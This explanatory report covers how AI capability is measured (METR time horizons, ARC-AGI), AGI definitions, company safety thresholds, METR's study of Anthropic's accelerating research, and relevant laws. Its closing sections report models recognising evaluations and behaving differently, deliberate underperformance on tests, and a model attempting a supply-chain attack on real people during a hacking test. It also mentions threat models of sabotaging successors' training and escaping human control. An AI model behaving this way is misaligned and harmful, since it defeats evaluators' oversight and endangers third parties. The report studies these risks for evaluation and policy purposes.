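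Whether any of this is learning depends on the definition. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files as it plays. Nobody trains the model on the test games. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so they could count this as learning. Hendrycks and colleagues might see it as another workaround for a model that can't form lasting memories.

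### What Legg and Hassabis mean by AGI

Two founders of Google DeepMind use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for quite different levels of ability. One of them, Shane Legg, helped to popularise it in the early 2000s for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In November 2026 he estimated a more than 50% chance that a system just meeting this standard, which he calls "Minimal AGI", would exist before 2028.

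Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. His forecast sounds like Legg's, but Legg's standard is an ordinary person, and almost no human could pass the Einstein Test.

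### One model, several definitions

A model with a long horizon can still score very low on a test of learning ability. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite. R&D World reports that it led the first ARC-AGI-3 ranking with a score of only 0.50%.

The games were short tasks for people. Participants in ARC Prize's study attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 imply a success rate of about 91% on software tasks of that length. The ARC score is not a success rate, but the difference is still very large.

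| Definition | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ngo | Not a 12-hour AGI on this evidence. The scale covers most cognitive tasks, and learning a new game is on the one-hour list |
| Morris and colleagues | An Emerging AGI with much stronger performance in software, because generality requires learning new skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not an AGI, but possibly a high score |
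| Chollet | Not an AGI, because it learned the games far less efficiently than people |
| Legg | Not an AGI if a typical person can learn such games |
| Hassabis | Not an AGI, because its abilities were too uneven |

The model is not an AGI under any of the definitions, but the failure matters much more under some than others. For Chollet, it is decisive. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the most closely related abilities are working out hidden rules (4 points) and adapting to feedback (1 point). A model that scored zero on both and had no lasting memory could still score 85 if it were perfect at everything else.

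OpenAI's charter instead defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A model that is bad at learning new games could meet this definition if most paid work needs little new learning. A long horizon is more relevant to this definition than to the others, although software is only part of the economy.

The best models did not keep this profile for long. By November, the leading systems combined horizons of about a work week with nearly perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores. This fits the view that success on long tasks is linked to general ability. But developers had also had eight months to work on a well-known test, so the scores can't show whether the learning ability came from general progress or from effort aimed at this kind of game.

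### Is the measure narrow, or is it oversold?

Critics are right that time horizons are a narrow measure. METR's tasks come mainly from three technical fields, and METR agrees that its results do not cover all intellectual work.

METR plainly denies on its results page that the horizon measures general intelligence, so the claim that it presents the horizon that way is mostly false. But its wording has sometimes been loose. METR announced the measure in March 2025 under the title *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and the word "software" appears only in the paper's later title. METR has also described the horizon as a measure of "AI capability compared to humans" without stating the limits.

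There is good evidence for the third claim, that the measure's name and publicity suggest more than it shows. TheName "time horizon" doesn't mention a subject area. Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared its chart to Moore's law, the long-running trend of steady exponential growth in chips' power. They think the chart has convinced many people that AI as a whole is advancing exponentially.

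ARC-AGI has a stronger version of the same problem, because "AGI" is part of its name. After GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or named a test. ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning for Astra, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that much of life lacks.

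AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

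## How do companies and governments use these measures?

AI companies' safety policies tie safeguards to narrow abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or doing the work of the company's own researchers, rather than to whether a model counts as an AGI. Several laws now require the largest developers to publish policies of this kind. Time horizons and capability indices can be part of the evidence that a model has one of these abilities, but they are rarely enough on their own.

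### From a measurement to a decision

A company starts with a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm. One threat model in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is automated research. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, every other dangerous ability could arrive very quickly, perhaps before anyone has safeguards ready.

The company then chooses a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the threat becomes serious enough to act on. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic can reach the threshold for automated research in two ways. Its models might become good enough to "fully substitute for" all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Or AI progress might undergo a "dramatic acceleration", running at double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest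 extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that continued progress would bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of AI progress can require more than doubling the rate at which methods improve. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) triples and better methods make each calculation three times as effective. Together these act like a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If compute still only tripled, methods would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' improvement at the original rate.

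Nobody can observe this kind of progress directly, so Anthropic tracks how steeply its models' scores rise over time on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Earlier, for its February 2026 Risk Report on the dangers of its current models, it relied on a weaker substitute, a survey of staff about their use of Claude. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, because few people had answered and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own evaluations of the model.

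A safety margin allows for errors in the test and for progress before the next test. Suppose a company decides that a 50% time horizon of 160 hours would be dangerous. If its estimates could be half the true value, it should treat a measured horizon of 80 hours as dangerous. If horizons also double every four months and new safeguards take four months to build, the company has to start building them when the measured horizon reaches 40 hours.

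The last part is the required action. Once a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees or the models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of how Claude behaves, and Risk Reports that outside experts review. As a firm rule, Anthropic must complete a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

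If Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold, it commits to delaying development as needed when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one as capable and it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

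### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Its policy now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which includes much stronger protection against states stealing models.

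The thresholds have also changed. In 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The 2026 version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) have similar thresholds. The table paraphrases them.

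| Company | Threshold for AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models can replace all its researchers, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major cause | Logging, security research, alignment checks and external review |
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | The model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security |
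| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Stronger security and a review of the argument for safety |
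| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security and a similar review |

OpenAI has since changed some of its rules. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite them. In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It also began to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

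None of the thresholds in the table is a specific time horizon or ECI score. Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's one-fifth are numbers, but they describe the pace of a company's progress, which people have to estimate from several kinds of evidence. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, so even a halt depends on a judgment that the model has reached the threshold for it.

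Autonomy is harder to reduce to a single threshold. Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The concern is that such a system could secretly sabotage its successors' training or the evidence about their safety. The threshold has no numerical cutoff, and it depends on how a company uses the model as well as on what the model can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed long-range autonomy as a subject for research and set no formal levels for it. Google DeepMind had exploratory levels for a model's ability to reason about undermining human control.

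System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, show how the measures enter these decisions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, in August 2025, included METR's finding that the model had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, meaning it could do work of that length about half the time. METR used this with other evidence to argue that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging an AI company. The short horizon supported this argument because even if the true figure were much higher, the model would still be far from replacing a research team.

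By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was much nearer its threshold, and its system cards estimated the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that the card for a new Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, raised the estimate to about 1.7. These figures are close enough to two that the details of the calculation matter.

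### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic to study whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any change AI had caused. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

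METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not test those models itself and had not asked to. For each model, METR could use the date when most employees got access. This matters because a model can help build its successor months before the public sees it, or without ever being released. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely.

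In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or statistical method. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about as well. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, so the newest and most important scores depend on a shrinking number of hard tasks.

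The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR based its overall conclusion on more than AECI. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Some disagreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Models have been weaker at work that calls for judgment, and a company could double its rate of progress on well-specified tasks without doubling it on that work.

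### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

A company's progress can speed up because it hires more people, buys more computers or finds a better training method. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

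The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. This calculation is rough because the 80% describes October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average since the previous October.

In the interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's Slack chat, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The programmers in its 2025 trial had believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

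METR did not find that AI was improving itself without people. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. METR also saw no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of compute or data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check whether one is likely later.

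### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, say where a redaction mattered, and list the kinds of evidence it could not show. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

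Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, because a detailed explanation of how a company doubled its pace could show competitors how to do the same. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR pointed out that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would rather have a redacted report than none, but he wants the US Congress to demand the full version.

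METR's access also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

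### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic stated in its public Risk Report of August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

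In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger does. METR also found that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. A reader could easily have concluded from it that Anthropic was safely below the threshold, when Anthropic's own best estimate was almost at it.

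By November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company's investor filing warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy covers acceleration that the company observes or expects, and METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, which it attributed mostly to AI.

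Her reading is reasonable, but the published numbers are inconclusive. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest progress Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 may make the later increase look larger. If that stretch was unusually slow, a pace 1.9 times as fast could still be well under double Anthropic's fastest sustained pace. The redacted evidence might resolve this either way.

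If Cotra is right, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by far more than a factor of two. Training compute has kept growing at its old rate, so better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that methods would need to improve two to three times as fast as before. She then uses a simple economic model in which research output depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

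research output = √(labour × compute for experiments)

Without more compute, labour has to rise fourfold to double output and ninefold to triple it. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra's final guess is about tenfold, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. Both numbers are weak, because Cotra's relies on an assumed equal weighting of labour and compute, and the staff's comes from an informal poll.

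Cotra extrapolates from this to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better AI, which speeds up research further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the study as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. A doubling without faster growth in compute is evidence against the view that compute already limits research tightly. But compute could still become the limit after a few more doublings, when AI can suggest experiments much faster than anyone can run them.

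### What the laws require

The laws on advanced AI mostly let developers choose the tests and thresholds. Whether a developer has to comply depends on other quantities.

| Law or code | Who has to comply | What it requires on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | State-of-the-art evaluations. Signatories of the code also define risk tiers, apply safety margins and generally use outside evaluators |
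| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers publish how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and summarise the results for new models |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, much as in California |
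| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

The European code has the most detailed provisions. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must define its risk tiers by what models can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next tier. The code lists autonomy, long-term planning and the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. It does not prescribe METR's time horizon or any other single measure.

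California's law requires a large developer to explain its thresholds but doesn't set them, so a developer could comply with thresholds that its critics consider much too high, as long as it published and followed them. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also report to the state on risks from using its models internally, which matters for automated research because the most relevant models may never be released to the public.

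The Californian law defines a "catastrophic" incident as one that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's policy uses the word for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence. The company therefore handles its legal duties in a separate document, and a model can pass one assessment without passing the other.

New York's law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Illinois law is the first US state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Until those audits start, outside checks on developers' capability tests in the United States remain largely voluntary, and evaluators such as METR depend on the access companies choose to give.

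### Why laws count computing power and revenue

Lawmakers base legal duties on training compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an official can check it against records. The developer then knows in advance which rules apply. An evaluator can fully test a model's capabilities only after training, and the result depends on the scaffold, the tasks and the effort spent on elicitation. If legal duties began at a particular time horizon, a developer could avoid them by testing its model badly.

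Revenue thresholds serve a different purpose, which is to spare universities and small firms the cost of rules meant for companies that can afford teams of evaluators. Revenue is also even easier to check. But a young company with little income can build a very capable model. In California, such a company still has to publish basic information about a new frontier model, but not a full framework for managing its risks.

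Training compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model after two years with about a ninth of the compute, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well below California's limit and barely above the European one. The EU's lawmakers expected this problem, so the AI Act lets the European Commission change the limit and classify models below it as posing systemic risk. The Act's preamble also calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute figure.

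METR's study at Anthropic shows another weakness of monitoring training compute. METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration, so an official who monitored only that growth would have seen nothing unusual in the year when progress roughly doubled. Compute can still be useful for deciding which companies to examine, but finding out how dangerous their models are requires testing them.

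### Governments' own measurements

Some public bodies do this testing or collect the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that evaluates advanced models, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report applied time horizons to hacking and found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months. Officials can use such a trend to estimate how long they may have to prepare, but it does not require companies to do anything, because the institute advises the government and cannot block a model.

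The International AI Safety Report has an even wider audience. This review of the evidence is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it does not recommend policies. Its February 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Half an hour is close to the 80% horizons of late 2025. The best 50% horizons were several hours by then, so using the stricter standard gave policymakers a much more cautious picture.

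METR also has direct links with public bodies. According to its website, METR is a partner of the UK institute, belongs to a research consortium run by NIST in the United States, and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. METR's methods can therefore influence official evaluations even where no law mentions them.

### A Keeling Curve for AI

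In 1958 the American scientist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. The concentration was then about 315 parts per million, and it has since passed 420. The chart of his measurements, known as the Keeling Curve, gave scientists and governments a simple record of a change that nobody could see. It gave them a common starting point for arguing about how much warming would follow and what to do about it, though it did not settle either question.

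In 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared METR's time-horizon chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. As Nguyen and Fithian describe his argument, the curve helped guide global climate strategy, and METR's chart could do the same for the risks of AI. A government that saw agents' time horizons lengthen from minutes to days could prepare before any particular model caused a disaster, and could also see whether a policy meant to slow progress was working.

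Nguyen and Fithian point out that carbon dioxide is a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of tasks and curve. Two good instruments in the same place will give matching carbon dioxide readings. METR also revised the tasks behind its chart within a year of first publishing it, while the value of Keeling's record comes largely from decades of consistent measurement. Climate scientists can use physics to work out how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. No comparable theory connects a 40-hour horizon to a level of danger, so companies need threat models and thresholds as well as a chart.

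Despite these differences, the chart has entered political debate. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped prompt calls for slower AI development before the idea became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026. They name Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates. The chart is useful to their case because it shows how fast horizons are growing as well as how long they are. If horizons double every few months, they may double several times during the year it takes to build a safeguard, which may then come too late.

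By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was making a similar argument. While METR's researchers were still working at the company, he published an essay urging developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Chan and Huamani report that he also called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

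## Can the measures mislead those who make decisions?

Companies, politicians and campaigners now cite these scores, even though the people who produce them call them imprecise. A misread score can lead a company to release a dangerous model or to spend months guarding against a danger that doesn't exist. How much the imprecision matters depends on the decision. A score precise enough to show that agents are improving fast may be too imprecise for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

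### A trigger at 40 hours

Suppose a company promises to strengthen its security before it uses any model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours or more. It tests a new model and gets the same result METR published for Claude Opus 4.6, an estimate of 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The company didn't specify whether the 40-hour threshold applies to the estimate, the lower bound or the upper bound.

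| Number compared with 40 hours | Decision on this model | Estimate at which the company would act |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | Strengthen security now | About 7 hours |
| Estimate | Wait | 40 hours |
| Lower end of the interval | Wait | About 91 hours |

The last column assumes that the ratio of each end of the interval to the estimate stays the same as models improve. If horizons double every four months, a company that uses the upper end acts about ten months earlier than one that uses the estimate, and a company that uses the lower end acts about five months later.

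A company that acts too early spends money and engineers' time on protections that nobody needs yet. Its customers wait for a useful model, and a less careful competitor may release one first. Acting too late can allow harm that is impossible to undo. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can keep using them whatever the company does afterwards.

The company can weigh these errors against each other. If p is the chance that the true horizon is at least 40 hours, acting now is worthwhile when

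p × cost of acting too late > (1 − p) × cost of acting too early

If the upper half of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, p is about 8%. The company should then act if acting late would be more than about 11 times as bad as acting early. That could easily be the case for protection against theft, but not for a measure that only adds paperwork. The 8% is rough because METR's interval leaves out errors in the human completion times.

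The number a company acts on also affects how carefully it tests. If it uses the upper end of the interval, it has a reason to pay for more tasks, because a narrower interval lets it wait longer before acting. But if it uses the lower end, a small, imprecise test lets it wait longer.

If a trigger were set closer to the estimate, whether it applied would depend on details unrelated to danger. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to about eight or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A trigger at 13 hours would have applied to the model in February and stopped applying in March, when METR corrected its curve fitting.

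METR publishes uncertainty intervals with its estimates and asks people to take them literally. Its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons put Claude Opus 4.5 at almost five hours, but said it was unclear whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The note also saw little point in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. But the intervals often don't reach decision-makers. Transformer describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots of METR's graph, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work.

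### When the tasks run out

A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if the model fails some of the tasks. METR relied on such failures in 2025 when it gave reassurance about GPT-5. Once a model passes nearly everything, the test can no longer show that it is below the threshold, but passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

Suppose the five longest tasks in a suite each take a person 30 hours. With a typical slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives a model with a 40-hour horizon a 56% chance of completing each one, and a model with a 400-hour horizon a 90% chance. The weaker model would complete at least four of the five about 27% of the time. An evaluator who saw four successes could not confidently tell a model at the 40-hour trigger from one with a horizon ten times as long.

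Saturation can mislead readers in opposite directions, depending on the test. Lee cites MMLU, an older collection of exam questions on which the best models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so models can't legitimately score much higher. A reader who saw only those scores might have concluded that progress had stopped. On METR's chart, the estimates kept rising while the intervals widened, and a reader who ignored the intervals might have seen a sudden leap. Lee thought it was impossible to tell in April 2026 whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

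Longer tasks would help, but someone first has to time people doing them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. If half the attempts failed, as they did on METR's earlier tasks, three successful timings on each of 20 tasks would cost up to about $1 million. A large AI company could easily afford this. It is much harder to find experienced programmers who will take a month away from their jobs, and by the time they finish, the models will have improved again.

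Companies therefore turn to staff surveys and expert judgment. Employees use new models on long, messy projects unlike those in any test suite, often months before the public can, so they may notice abilities that a saturated test would miss. But they can also be badly wrong, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were about their own speed.

Expert judgment can also be hard to check. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data about each new model and then decides by "vibes" whether it has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good, but he wants the company to explain what higher result on its biology tests would have changed its decision. He also disputes its judgment that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. Anthropic made that judgment within days of METR's estimate that the company's progress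 had roughly doubled.

Even experts who try to be explicit depend on the measurements they are given. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's study of Anthropic, the earliest of their forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. After the study, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Their new forecast relies heavily on an estimate that METR itself considered very uncertain.

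### Training for the score

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it to control something. In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a model's score on hacking puzzles can be a fair sign of its general skill with computers as long as nobody cares much about the score. If a high score attracts customers, a developer has a reason to train its model on puzzles, and the score then rises faster than the general skill.

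A safety threshold can reverse a company's incentive to show that its model has a long horizon. A long horizon helps the company advertise the model, but if it triggers expensive safeguards, the company benefits from a short one. The company could get a shorter measured horizon by putting little effort into elicitation, which is harder to detect than cheating because nobody sees the tasks the model might otherwise have completed.

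METR's suite is vulnerable to the targeted training that *How to game the METR plot* describes. METR's note on limits makes the more general point that if a program can grade a task, a developer can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating performance in real work, METR would have to make its tests more realistic than the companies' own training problems, which it says is hard.

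Private tasks prevent a developer from training on the exact questions, and they keep answers off the internet, where a model might find them. They can't prevent training on the same kinds of problem, especially when the evaluator has publicly described the subjects. Evaluators also usually test a closed model on its developer's servers, so keeping the tasks secret depends partly on the developer's promises. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for problems like the confusing instructions and faulty scorers that METR has repeatedly found in its own suite.

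Training a model for a test does not always make its score misleading. A developer that trains its model on hacking puzzles may make it better at hacking, and a company worried about cyberattacks should want a test that detects this. The score misleads more when somebody uses it to predict performance in law or management. Goodhart's law therefore weakens forecasts about other kinds of work more than it weakens warnings about the skill the test directly measures.

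### Models that recognise a test

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on tests it ran before models' release. It found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The finding limits what evaluators can infer from good behaviour, although a model may consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and a model that does suspect a test may behave no differently. If a model suspects a test in 480 of 500 runs, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If it would misbehave in 5% of such cases, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 runs shows any misbehaviour, and the 480 may not reveal it either.

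The size of the effect is mostly unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. The analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to the post, Anthropic did not report how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Those facts would be more useful than a count of how often the model suspected a test, because recognising a test would not make the results less trustworthy if the model always behaved the same way.

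Models can also suspect a test when real people are at risk. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. It planned a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replicated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

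Evaluators should give more weight to bad behaviour in a test than to good behaviour. Ability scores have a similar asymmetry, because a model can fail a task on purpose but can't complete one beyond its ability without cheating. The possibility of deliberate failure therefore casts much more doubt on a finding that a model is below a threshold than on a finding that it is above one.

METR wrote in early 2026 that models typically recognize when evaluators are testing them and behave better then, and that capable models might also underperform on purpose on tests of ability. It has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch this. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it concluded, partly from an AI review of the model's written reasoning, that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.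 This is good evidence for GPT-5, but it relies on reasoning that people or other models can read and trust. AISI warned in its December report that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

### Dangers that software tasks do not measure

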